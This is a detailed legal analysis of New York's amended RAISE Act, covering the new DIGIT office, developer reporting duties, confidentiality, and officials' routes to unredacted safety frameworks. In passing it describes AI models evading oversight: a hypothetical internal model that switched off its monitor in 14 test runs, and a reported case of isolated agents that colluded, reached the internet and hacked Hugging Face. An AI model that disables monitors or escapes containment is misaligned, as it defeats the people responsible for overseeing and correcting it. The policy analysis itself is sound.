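State officials expected the amendment to be law by then. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told the Public Press that missing the date would mean the state's whole legislative apparatus was not doing its job. Atleson doubted that anyone in the state government was "treating that date as real". The legislature finished in time, with the Assembly passing S8828 on 11 March. But the bill did not go to the governor until 20 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and she signed it a week later.

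The access clause was in force from 19 March to 26 March. The new start date in S8828 applied only from 27 March, and nothing in the bill covers those earlier days retroactively.

It is unclear whether the access clause stayed in force, because the amendment postponed the start date of a law that had already taken effect. One could argue that the law remains in force until the legislature repeals it, and that changing its start date afterwards does nothing. If so, the attorney general could still use the access clause in December 2026.

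One could also argue that the 2026 text is already in force. Under section 5, the repeal and the new article take effect on the same date as the 2025 law. If that date was 19 March, the 2026 text would have applied as soon as Hochul signed it.

Neither argument is likely to succeed, because each would make the bill's "January 1, 2027" date pointless, and courts generally try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

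The access clause might not have been much use even during the eight days. A company that had released all its models by 18 March could have argued that it owed the state nothing until its next release, and the eight days would have ended before it resolved the dispute with the attorney general. A company that broke the law during that period might still be liable in theory, because New York's General Construction Law generally preserves penalties for violations that happened before a repeal.

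No published source seems to discuss whether officials had a right to unredacted protocols that week, and there is no sign that any of them asked for them.

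## The new state office and what developers must send it

From 1 January 2027, New York officials will learn about the risks of frontier models mainly from what developers publish on their websites and report to DIGIT, the new state office. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the 2026 text published by the New York State Senate, does not name DIGIT and refers only to "an office within the Department of Financial Services" that reports to the department's superintendent and implements the Act.

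The office's name comes from Governor Hochul, who in January 2026 proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust to oversee the state's AI regulations in general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The RAISE Act will therefore probably be only part of the office's work.

### DIGIT's staff and funding

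The Department of Financial Services (DFS), which houses the new office, supervises New York's banks and insurers, and its staff are used to handling confidential reports from large companies. Since 2017 it has required the companies it licenses to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI incidents. DFS examiners can inspect a state bank's records, but the Act contains no similar power over AI developers.

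On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, who will be deputy director and oversee the rollout of the Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), DFS staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months. Hochul also brought in the state's Office of Information Technology Services and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The Division could probably have requested full safety protocols under the 2025 text. The mix of staff will matter because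 a lawyer can check whether a report arrived on time but may not notice that the test behind it was weak.

Large frontier developers will pay for the Act's administration in "pro rata shares", much as banks and insurers pay for their supervision by DFS. The Act sets no cap on the total and no measure for dividing it. If running the Act costs $6 million a year and four companies register, with revenues of $1 billion, $9 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion, each would pay $1.5 million under an equal split. Under a split by revenue, the smallest would pay $100,000 and the largest $3 million. The money can only cover the costs of this Act, so DIGIT will need other funding for any wider work on AI.

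### The research centre at Binghamton

DIGIT may get some of the technical knowledge it needs from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), which Hochul launched in November 2026. The centre is at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), and has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that more than 80 researchers will test and evaluate advanced AI systems and safety frameworks there, using Empire AI's computers.

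The researchers will study, among other things, whether AI systems are secure, whether someone can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. SUNY said in January that the centre aimed to be the country's only public academic centre for foundational technical research into AI safety, security and transparency. Reviewing companies' frameworks is more practical work, and it is not yet clear how much of the researchers' time it will take.

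The Act does not mention the centre, so its researchers have no special right to see anything. They can read the same redacted frameworks as everyone else. They could still use these to test, for example, whether a released model refuses the requests it should refuse under its developer's framework. But they can't check a redacted threshold, and they need a company's permission to test a model it uses only internally.

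DIGIT might be able to share some of its confidential reports with the centre. The Act lets it send them to "other governmental entities", and a state university arguably counts as one. DIGIT would have to decide whether academics who may also work with AI companies should see them.

### What developers must send

Developers have to send DIGIT three kinds of document, and members of the public can send it one of them.

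| | Disclosure statement | Internal-use summary | Critical safety incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers, and members of the public if they wish |
| What it contains | Names, addresses, major owners and three contacts | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use |
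| When | Before operating in New York, then at least every two years | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | Within 72 hours |
| Exempt from the state's public-records law | No specific exemption | Yes, but with a faulty cross-reference | Yes |

None of these documents is a frontier AI framework, and none has to include the redacted parts of one.

### Registration

Section 1428 of the state's code, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January.

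That deadline may be awkward for companies close to the $500 million revenue threshold, because they might have to register before their accountants know whether they exceeded it. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so on 1 January 2027 it will depend on revenue through the previous day.

The statement mostly covers who owns the company. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer only has to list owners of 50 percent or more, and many public companies have none. The state will therefore learn much more about a private developer's investors than about a public one's, although a public company's large shareholders usually appear in federal filings.

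A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially. A new investor with a 5 percent stake would probably count as a material change, so a private company that is raising money quickly may have to file several times in two years.

The company must also name three contacts. The main one is responsible for "receiving inquiries" about the Act from DIGIT or other government bodies. Officials will therefore know whom to call with a question about a report, although nothing in the section expressly requires that person to answer.

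The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". This could let DIGIT add any question to the form, or it could refer only to the names, addresses, owners and contacts that the section then lists. The narrower reading seems slightly more natural in a section about registration, but a court could adopt either.

If a company fails to register or doesn't correct false information, DIGIT can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day, plus any share of the costs it owes. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to register. The $1 million fines that Chip Dispatch's headline links to the portal fall under the attorney general's separate power to seek penalties.

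The penalty clause's wording could also cause problems. The clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but the Act defines large frontier developers and not large frontier models. A court would probably work out what the drafters meant.

Publicity may be a stronger incentive to register than the fine. DIGIT must publish a list of registered companies, so journalists and competitors will be able to see who is missing.

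### Internal-use summaries

Every three months, large frontier developers must send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. A company can ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT must agree. The clause does not let DIGIT speed up the schedule on its own, even if it hears that a company has started using a much more capable model. If the first three months run from the day the Act takes effect, the first summaries will be due around the end of March 2027.

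Spangler and WRFA both report that companies must file quarterly "assessments", which would give DIGIT much more information than the Act requires. A hypothetical case shows how much a summary can leave out. A company wants to let an unreleased model write and run code on its own systems, so its staff spend six weeks testing whether the model would interfere with the software that monitors it. Their 90-page assessment includes the test tasks, records of 14 runs in which the model switched off the monitor, a disagreement between two teams about how serious this is, and a decision to go ahead with extra monitoring.

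The summary might read, "We tested whether the model would circumvent oversight, found isolated instances and added monitoring. We consider the remaining risk low." All of this could be true, but DIGIT would not learn that there were 14 instances, how many runs there were or that one team objected.

The Act sets no minimum content for these summaries, so they don't have to name the model, describe the tests or give the results. This is odd, because the summaries that companies publish when they release a new model must cover the results of their assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. A company could therefore tell the public more about a released model than it tells the state, in confidence, about one that it uses only internally.

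The rules on redaction don't apply here either, because they cover only documents that companies publish. A developer has no express right to black out part of a summary, but it has little need for one because it can leave the sensitive material out. The five-year retention rule doesn't cover the assessment behind the summary, so the company in the example could delete its 90 pages afterwards unless it had promised in its framework to keep them.

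The Act offers some protection against dishonest summaries. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements, so a company could break the law by telling DIGIT that a model had never switched off the monitor when it had. A summary that mentioned "isolated instances" would be harder to challenge, and officials would need to see the full assessment, or hear from someone who had read it, to know there was anything to challenge.

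### Whether a company has to assess internal use at all

The reporting clause requires a company to summarise any assessment of the risks of its internal use, but does not require it to make one. If the clause stood alone, a company that never assessed those risks could send DIGIT nothing and still comply.

The rules for frontier AI frameworks mostly close this gap. A large frontier developer's framework must describe in detail how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". A framework that said the company made no such assessments would be hard to reconcile with either requirement.

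The company then has to follow its framework. If it promises an assessment and doesn't carry it out, the attorney general can seek a penalty. So large frontier developers must make some assessments of internal use, but this duty comes from the framework rules, and each company decides most of what it involves.

A company might, for instance, promise to assess each new model before its staff start using it extensively. If it begins using one model in January and another in November, it will have something to summarise in only two quarters of the year. It doesn't have to file a report for the other two. An official who receives nothing in July would need to check the company's framework to see whether an assessment was due, and the framework might be too vague to show this.

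A company that promises monthly assessments will have at least three to summarise every quarter, and will break the law if it skips one. A competitor that promises one assessment per model has less work and less legal risk. The Act doesn't set a minimum frequency, but DIGIT could reduce this difference by persuading companies to adopt similar schedules.

The Act doesn't define "assessment" either. A formal report to the company's board surely counts, but it's less clear whether a memo from two worried engineers does. The reporting clause probably also covers an outside evaluator's report on the company's internal use, because it isn't limited to the developer's own assessments. If companies start calling such documents "reviews" or "notes" to avoid summarising them, DIGIT may have to write a definition.

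### Critical safety incident reports

Smaller frontier developers don't have to register or send internal-use summaries, but they must report critical safety incidents. The Act defines four kinds of incident, including a theft of model weights that leads to injury and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missed report only from large frontier developers.

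An incident report can be brief. DIGIT's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't need fields for logs, the name of the model or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Suppose its engineers have strong evidence by noon on Monday, but its managers don't formally reach a conclusion until Thursday afternoon. The report is due at noon on Thursday if the clock starts with the engineers' evidence, or on Sunday afternoon if it starts with the managers' conclusion.

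The word "or" could be read to allow the later deadline, but the reading that requires the earlier one is more convincing. A company will nearly always have a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so the reasonable-belief test would be pointless if the company could wait for the determination. The sponsors also fought to get that test into the bill.

If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority may not be DIGIT or even be in New York, which makes sense because a New York office of financial regulators could do little about a chemical attack in Texas. The developer probably still has to send DIGIT a report within 72 hours, but the Act makes the 72-hour rule "subject to" the 24-hour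 one, so a company could argue that one warning is enough.

A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended version, but doesn't have to. This is a significant weakness, because companies often know very little three days after a serious incident. For example, a developer could report that a model got into a system it shouldn't have, discover the following week that the model had been there for a month, and have no duty under this section to tell the state.

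Members of the public can file reports through the same channel, and employees presumably can too, since the Act doesn't define who counts as the public. DIGIT must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Outsiders may have trouble completing the form, because they usually won't know whether an incident involved internal use.

The Act also allows for a possible federal reporting system. DIGIT can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least roughly as strict as New York's. A developer could then follow the federal rules instead, as long as it told DIGIT and sent the office a copy of each report when it reported to the federal authorities. A developer that did so would violate New York's Act if it broke the federal rules. Developers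 would still have to send internal-use summaries.

### Who can read the reports

The 2026 text has confidentiality rules that the old access clause lacked, although the documents they protect are less sensitive than a full safety protocol. DIGIT must provide a confidential way to submit internal-use summaries and take "all reasonable precautions" to protect them from unauthorised access and limit them to authorised staff. These precautions apply only to reports about internal use, so they don't cover an incident report about a released model.

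Both kinds of report are meant to be exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption works for incident reports, but the drafters seem to have cited the wrong section for the summaries. The exemption covers a report of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, and section 1421 doesn't require companies to send the state anything.

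The mistake probably came from copying California's SB 53. In that law, the duty to send summaries is in the same section as the rules on frameworks, and the exemption in the next section refers back to it. New York's drafters moved the duty into the section that contains the exemption but apparently forgot to update the reference.

A journalist seeking a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it, and New York courts tend to read exemptions from the records law narrowly. DIGIT could reasonably reply that the words "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" describe the assessments rather than the report, since companies assess internal use under the frameworks that section 1421 requires. That reading makes sense of the clause, although it might leave out an assessment that a company made outside its framework. A court could also correct the reference, because otherwise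 this part of the exemption would cover nothing.

Even if the journalist won that argument, DIGIT could still rely on the records law's ordinary exemptions. The legislature could fix the problem by changing one number. Until it does, companies have a small extra reason to keep their summaries vague.

Under a separate clause, any report that DIGIT passes to another government body is exempt from the records law. So if DIGIT sends a summary to the attorney general, the forwarded summary is clearly exempt, but the status of the original in DIGIT's files depends on how a court reads the faulty reference.

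Disclosure statements have no special exemption. DIGIT must leave the contacts' details off its published list, but anyone could request the rest of a statement, including the list of owners, and DIGIT could refuse only under the ordinary exemptions.

### Sharing reports with other agencies

DIGIT can send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. The Act suggests that DIGIT consider factors such as the severity of an incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. DIGIT may also consider the danger to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It doesn't have to ask the developer's permission or tell the developer that it has shared a report.

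DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports to the attorney general where appropriate, so it has to consider sharing them but can decide not to. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI laws, but the unit has no right to see the reports that might show a violation. In practice the two offices will probably cooperate, since DIGIT can't bring most cases itself.

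The legislature and the public will get much less detail. Starting on 1 January 2028, DIGIT must send an annual report to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees. The report must include anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, and any changes it recommends to the Act. WRFA describes the report as public. The Act doesn't tell DIGIT to publish it, but no exemption would keep it secret.

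Companies will be hard to keep anonymous when only a few are large enough to register. If DIGIT reviews two incidents in a year and one has already been in the news, readers will guess which company was involved. DIGIT may respond by making the report too general to be of much use. The report doesn't have to cover internal-use summaries, though DIGIT can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

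*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, Lawfare, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential AI safety reports securely between states. DFS is well placed to do this because state financial regulators already exchange information about companies that operate in many states.

Narayan's argument is based on the risks of models that the public never sees. AI companies often use models internally that are more advanced than their public products and sometimes have fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet,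 and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. State officials who read only published reports might not know that such a model exists.

The proposal looks possible under the Act as it stands, since "other governmental entities" isn't limited to those in New York. The most serious of several obstacles is that New York can exempt reports from its own records law but not from another state's. If DIGIT sent a summary to a state with no similar exemption, someone there might be able to request it. DIGIT could avoid this by sharing only with states that protect such reports, but there may be very few.

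Another problem is that bank regulators use the financial-regulatory platform, but other states don't necessarily put them in charge of AI. In California, for example, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services. New York would have to add such agencies to the platform while keeping the reports from the many bank regulators already on it, because the Act limits internal-use reports to authorised staff.

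New York also can't require other states to share information in return. If the summaries contain as little detail as the Act allows, officials in every state on the platform would see the same three-sentence summaries.

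## How officials could still obtain unredacted documents

The duty to keep redacted material for five years would have little purpose if no official could read it. From January 2027, to obtain this material, DIGIT could make a rule, its parent department (DFS) could try its older subpoena powers, and the attorney general can investigate or sue. All of these take more work than the old access clause, under which an official only had to ask.

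### A rule under section 1429

The most promising route is section 1429, which lets DIGIT make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's text gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". California's law has no equivalent rulemaking power, a difference the law firm Davis Polk considers notable.

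A court would probably read "may consider" as allowing DIGIT to adopt new requirements, not just study them. The section is titled "Rulemaking authority", and an agency can study new requirements without statutory permission, so the sentence would have almost no effect if it authorized only study. A company might still argue that DIGIT can only study new requirements and then ask the legislature to enact them. That argument has some support elsewhere in the Act, which requires DIGIT's annual report to include any "recommended updates to this article".

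It is less clear whether a rule could require the complete framework, since section 1429 never uses the word "unredacted". The wording of the Act mostly favours DIGIT. The Act defines a framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols", so the redacted version on a company's website is only an edited copy. The right to redact applies when a developer "publishes documents to comply with" section 1421, and sending a document to DIGIT under a different section isn't publishing it. DIGIT's staff can also already read the redacted version online, so a rule that covered only that version would give them little more than a dated archive.

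The company's best reply is that the legislature once gave officials the unredacted protocol and then repealed the clause, so DIGIT can't bring it back by regulation. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), when it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on its own. However, the council was relying on a very general power over public health, whereas section 1429 specifically mentions the transmission of frameworks. The legislature also repealed the clause along with the rest of the 2025 text, and there is no public sign that it was rejecting official access in particular.

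Keeping the frameworks confidential would be harder. The Act's exemptions from the public-records law cover incident reports and reports on internal use, but not frameworks that companies send to DIGIT. A company could argue that the legislature would have protected complete frameworks if it had expected the state to hold them. DIGIT can't create an exemption by rule, because the records law recognises special exemptions only if a statute creates them. It would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions for trade secrets and safety. It might also let companies show its staff the full framework on a secure system without handing over a copy, although that would make it harder to compare versions.

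The phrase "sharing plans and protocols" is grammatically ambiguous and could matter as much as the reference to frameworks. It might mean plans for sharing information, such as how a company warns competitors about a dangerous flaw. It might also mean the act of sharing safety plans and testing protocols, in which case DIGIT could ask for documents that were never part of a framework.

Rules are "not limited to" the three examples, so a rule could in principle go further than the access clause did. The access clause probably didn't cover test results, but a rule could require the whole 90-page assessment in the earlier example, or at least the number of tests and how many the model failed. DIGIT could also use its power to implement the Act to specify when the five-year retention period starts.

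A rule proposed in December 2026 would not normally take effect before February 2027. The State Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule in the State Register, the state's official bulletin, and take comments for at least 60 days. Public.Law's *Administrative and Procedural Provisions*, an index of part of the Financial Services Law, lists a section on department actions that fall under that act. DIGIT could adopt a temporary emergency rule faster, but it would have to explain the emergency.

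DFS also has a general power to make rules, but it wouldn't help much here because it covers rules "involving financial products and services" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 302*).

News reports on DIGIT's first months don't mention any rule under section 1429. Spangler's report from September 2026 and EconoTimes' from November cover hiring, registration and incident reports, and neither describes access to frameworks as something DIGIT is working on. A proposal could still have appeared in the State Register without attracting attention. A rule on access may also have to compete with other ideas. Spangler reports that Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a system down.

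### The registration form and the company's contact

DIGIT could try to avoid the wait by asking companies on its registration form to attach their complete frameworks. Section 1428 requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A company without a current statement can't legally operate in the state, a threat that matters far more to a big company than the fine of $1,000 a day.

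This probably wouldn't work. The phrase more naturally refers to the registration details that follow it in the codified text (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*), and a section on registration would be a strange place for a power to collect trade secrets. "Information" in a statement also isn't obviously the same as a document attached to one. A company could answer a question about its framework in two sentences and say it had provided the information.

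A company could also object to a compulsory upload on the ground that DIGIT had made a rule without asking for comments. The State Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2020 New York Laws* (2020), exempts forms and instructions from the rulemaking process, but only those that "in themselves have no legal effect but are merely explanatory". A compulsory upload would have a legal effect, since a company that left it out might lose the right to operate. If the objection succeeded, DIGIT would have to go back to using section 1429.

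Even if a court allowed the upload, DIGIT might get a new copy only at the two-year renewal or after a major rewrite of the framework, so it would probably miss small edits.

Each company must name a contact person for "receiving inquiries," which gives officials an easier but weaker way to seek documents. An official could email that person on the first working day of January and ask for the full framework. The company could refuse, or possibly not reply, without clearly breaking the law.

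If a company does answer, it has to be careful, because the ban on misleading statements also applies to private replies. For example, if DIGIT asks whether a redacted threshold has changed since the last model and the company falsely says it hasn't, the attorney general may have a case. A cautious company may therefore decide that a short reply is safest.

### DFS subpoenas

On a quick reading, DFS already has the power it needs to obtain unredacted documents. Section 306 of the Financial Services Law (New York State Senate, *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records*) lets anyone the superintendent authorises to conduct "a hearing or investigation" demand "any books, papers, records, correspondence or other documents" that the superintendent considers relevant. Failing to produce them without just cause is a misdemeanour.

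The subpoena power does not mention banks or insurers. A later part of the same section, on documents for hearings, applies only to a "regulated person" under the financial services, insurance or banking laws. The drafters evidently knew how to limit a power to financial companies but did not limit the subpoena power that way.

However, DFS needs a lawful hearing or investigation before it can issue a subpoena. The New York State Senate's *Powers of the superintendent* gives the superintendent any powers that come from "any other law of this state", but the investigations it describes concern consumers of financial products and services. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) begins its definition of those products with ones from companies that DFS regulates under the banking or insurance laws. A general-purpose AI model is hard to classify as a financial product or service. The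 separate subpoena power in Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 38* doesn't solve this problem, since it covers only the superintendent's duties and powers under the Banking Law.

The RAISE Act provides for one type of hearing, which DIGIT must offer before it fines a company over its registration or share of the costs. A subpoena for that hearing seems legitimate. For example, if DIGIT suspected a company of hiding an investor with a 6 percent stake, DFS could probably demand the company's shareholder records, but it would struggle to justify also demanding the pass mark for a biological-weapons test.

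A broader argument relies on Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 404*, under which the superintendent may investigate if the department's financial frauds and consumer protection unit has "reasonable suspicion" of fraud or misconduct. The section covers the banking and insurance laws and "other laws pursuant to which the superintendent has investigatory or enforcement powers". DFS could argue that the RAISE Act is now one of those laws, and that a misleading framework is misconduct under it.

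This argument has two weak points. First, the RAISE Act gives its enforcement powers to DIGIT, which reports to the superintendent, rather than to the superintendent directly, though a court might not give that much weight. Second, and probably more important to a court, DIGIT's own enforcement powers cover only registration and payment, while the attorney general enforces the duties on frameworks, incidents and false statements. The most likely result is that DFS can use subpoenas to police registration but not to read redacted safety tests.

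Section 404 also preserves the superintendent's ability to help "any other entity in an investigation involving a violation of law". DFS staff who notice something odd in a report could therefore help the attorney general investigate, even if they couldn't get the documents themselves.

### The attorney general's investigations and lawsuits

The surest way to obtain a particular document is through the attorney general, as long as there is reason to suspect the company. The RAISE Act gives the office no new power to investigate, but section 1424 preserves remedies under existing law. One of these is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers businesses that commit repeated fraudulent or illegal acts and lets the attorney general issue subpoenas.

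The attorney general doesn't need proof of a violation to issue a subpoena. In Myerson v. Lentini Brothers (1973), New York's highest court required an agency to show that it had authority to investigate, that the documents were relevant and that there was some basis for the inquiry. This test is fairly easy to pass, but a general request to check every developer's redactions, which the access clause would have allowed, might fail it.

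Tips from employees could supply the basis for a subpoena. Spangler reports that in September 2026 the attorney general's office publicised a whistleblower portal for tech workers who know about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. For example, a company might redact a paragraph of its framework, claiming that it hides a numerical threshold "to protect public safety", and an engineer might report through the portal that the paragraph contains no number. The attorney general could then subpoena the full framework, along with related drafts, test results and emails. A subpoena can therefore cover much more than the access clause did, provided the company still has the material.

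Other companies' published frameworks could also give the attorney general a reason to ask for an unredacted copy. If five companies publish the same kind of threshold and a sixth blacks it out, the sixth may have redacted more than was "necessary", the Act's standard. This is weak evidence, since the sixth company may use a more sensitive test.

The attorney general could also get documents by suing, through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. New York's discovery rules cover whatever is "material and necessary" to the case, so a redacted passage would be hard to withhold if the dispute were about it. But the attorney general would need enough evidence to start the suit, and the judge could restrict who sees the documents.

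### What the attorney general can penalise

Under section 1427, the attorney general can ask a court to impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only large frontier developers can face these penalties. The section lists four kinds of violation, and failing to keep redacted material fits none of them well.

| Violation listed in section 1427 | Would throwing away redacted material count? |
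|---|---|
| Failing to publish or transmit "a compliant document" that the Act requires | Probably not. The document may have been fine when the company published it |
| Making a false or misleading statement that section 1421(4) prohibits | Only if the company also gave a misleading account of, for example, how it follows its framework |
| Failing to report an incident | No |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | Yes, if the framework promised to keep the material |

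The first row is the attorney general's best argument. The Act lets a company redact a document and, in the same subdivision, requires it to explain the redactions and keep what it removed. The attorney general could argue that a redacted document complies only while the company meets both conditions. That argument would be strong if the explanation were missing, because the explanation has to appear in the published document. It would be hard to sustain if the company failed to keep the removed material, because it implies that a framework published properly in 2027 would stop complying in 2029 if somebody deleted a file.

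If a company kept breaking its duty to retain the unredacted framework, the attorney general could seek an injunction under the Executive Law, but an injunction would achieve less once the document is gone. The ordinary rule against destroying evidence offers better protection. A company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, and a court can punish it for losing them, for instance by letting the jury assume that they were unfavourable. A letter from the attorney general telling a company to preserve its unredacted framework could therefore be more effective than the threat of a fine.

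Section 1427 would be much more useful to officials if DIGIT made a rule requiring companies to send it their frameworks. A company that refused would then be failing to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", if a court treated DIGIT's rule as part of what the article requires. Suppose the rule required a current copy every three months and a company refused for a year. If each refusal counted separately, the maximum penalty would be $10 million ($1 million for the first refusal and $3 million for each of the other three). That is 2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and 0.05 percent for one that makes $20 billion.

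### The ASSET unit

Most of this work will fall to the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November 2026. According to StateScoop, the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its leader is Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes described her as the "incoming leader" and reported that hiring was under way, so the unit may have few staff when the Act takes effect.

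James (2026) says in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* that the new unit will be part of the Economic Justice Division, work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, and advise the rest of the office on AI. That advice should help, because an investigator who obtains a full framework needs someone who can tell a strict test from a lax one, and the unit could provide that person.

The RAISE Act is only part of the unit's job. StateScoop also lists consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, along with laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children and AI-generated intimate images. Many of those problems will involve identifiable victims and complaints, which a suspicious redaction usually won't. The unit also has only the investigative powers the attorney general already had, because only the legislature could add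 more.

### How a company could resist

A company that receives a subpoena can ask a court to cancel or narrow it before handing over its secrets. The state's ordinary rules of civil procedure allow this. Section 306 applies those rules to DFS subpoenas, and they also cover the attorney general's. If the company does nothing, the state would usually have to ask a judge to order it to comply.

The US Constitution requires something similar for many administrative demands. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a local law that made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on the spot, because the owners had no chance to get a neutral review before facing punishment. A DIGIT rule on complete frameworks should meet this requirement, because the attorney general would have to go to court before a company paid anything under section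 1427. The rule would be safer if it also gave companies a few weeks to object.

Trade secrets justify controls on how officials handle a document, but they usually don't justify withholding it. New York courts can order a company to disclose a trade secret when a case requires it, and they can limit access to a few lawyers and experts. The state faces more risk if the secret becomes public. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed them after promising confidentiality. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them.

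The tobacco case shows why DIGIT would need to write strict confidentiality terms into any rule. Companies could still argue that those terms couldn't override the public-records law.

The outcome of a compelled speech challenge is harder to predict. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, although courts are more tolerant of requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. Handing over an existing document doesn't make a company say anything new, so an ordinary subpoena is fairly safe from this challenge. But the Act also makes large companies write frameworks and describe how they handle catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that this forces it to give opinions on a controversial subject.

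NetChoice v. Bonta (2024) would help the company. In that case, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a block on a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses had to give these assessments to the state's attorney general on request and did not have to publish them, but the court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The decision doesn't bind courts in New York, and California's law was about the effects of online content on children, while a framework is mostly about tests and security. If a New York court did accept the argument, companies might no longer have to write frameworks at all, let alone give officials access to them.

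### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

The federal government could make all of this irrelevant. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the 2025 text, President Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." Spangler reports that the order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. Davis Polk quotes the order as targeting "the most onerous and excessive" state laws.

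Parts of the order seem aimed at laws like New York's. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, though Congress has probably not given the commission power over AI models.

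A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so StateScoop overstates the order's effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The task force has to persuade a court that a state's law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and no federal statute sets general rules for frontier AI frameworks. Hochul's agreement to copy most of California's text may have made New York a less obvious target, but it also means that a successful case against one state's law would threaten the other's.

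Neither side had softened its position by September 2026. Hochul told reporters that Trump's approach was an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", according to Spangler. A White House official replied by email that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

Congress has much more power than the president to displace state laws. StateScoop reports that a coalition of state lawmakers wrote to Congress in June 2026 to oppose the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI regulation and authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. James had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against similar federal legislation. As of 18 November, the proposal was still a discussion draft that nobody had introduced, so it had no effect on New York's law.

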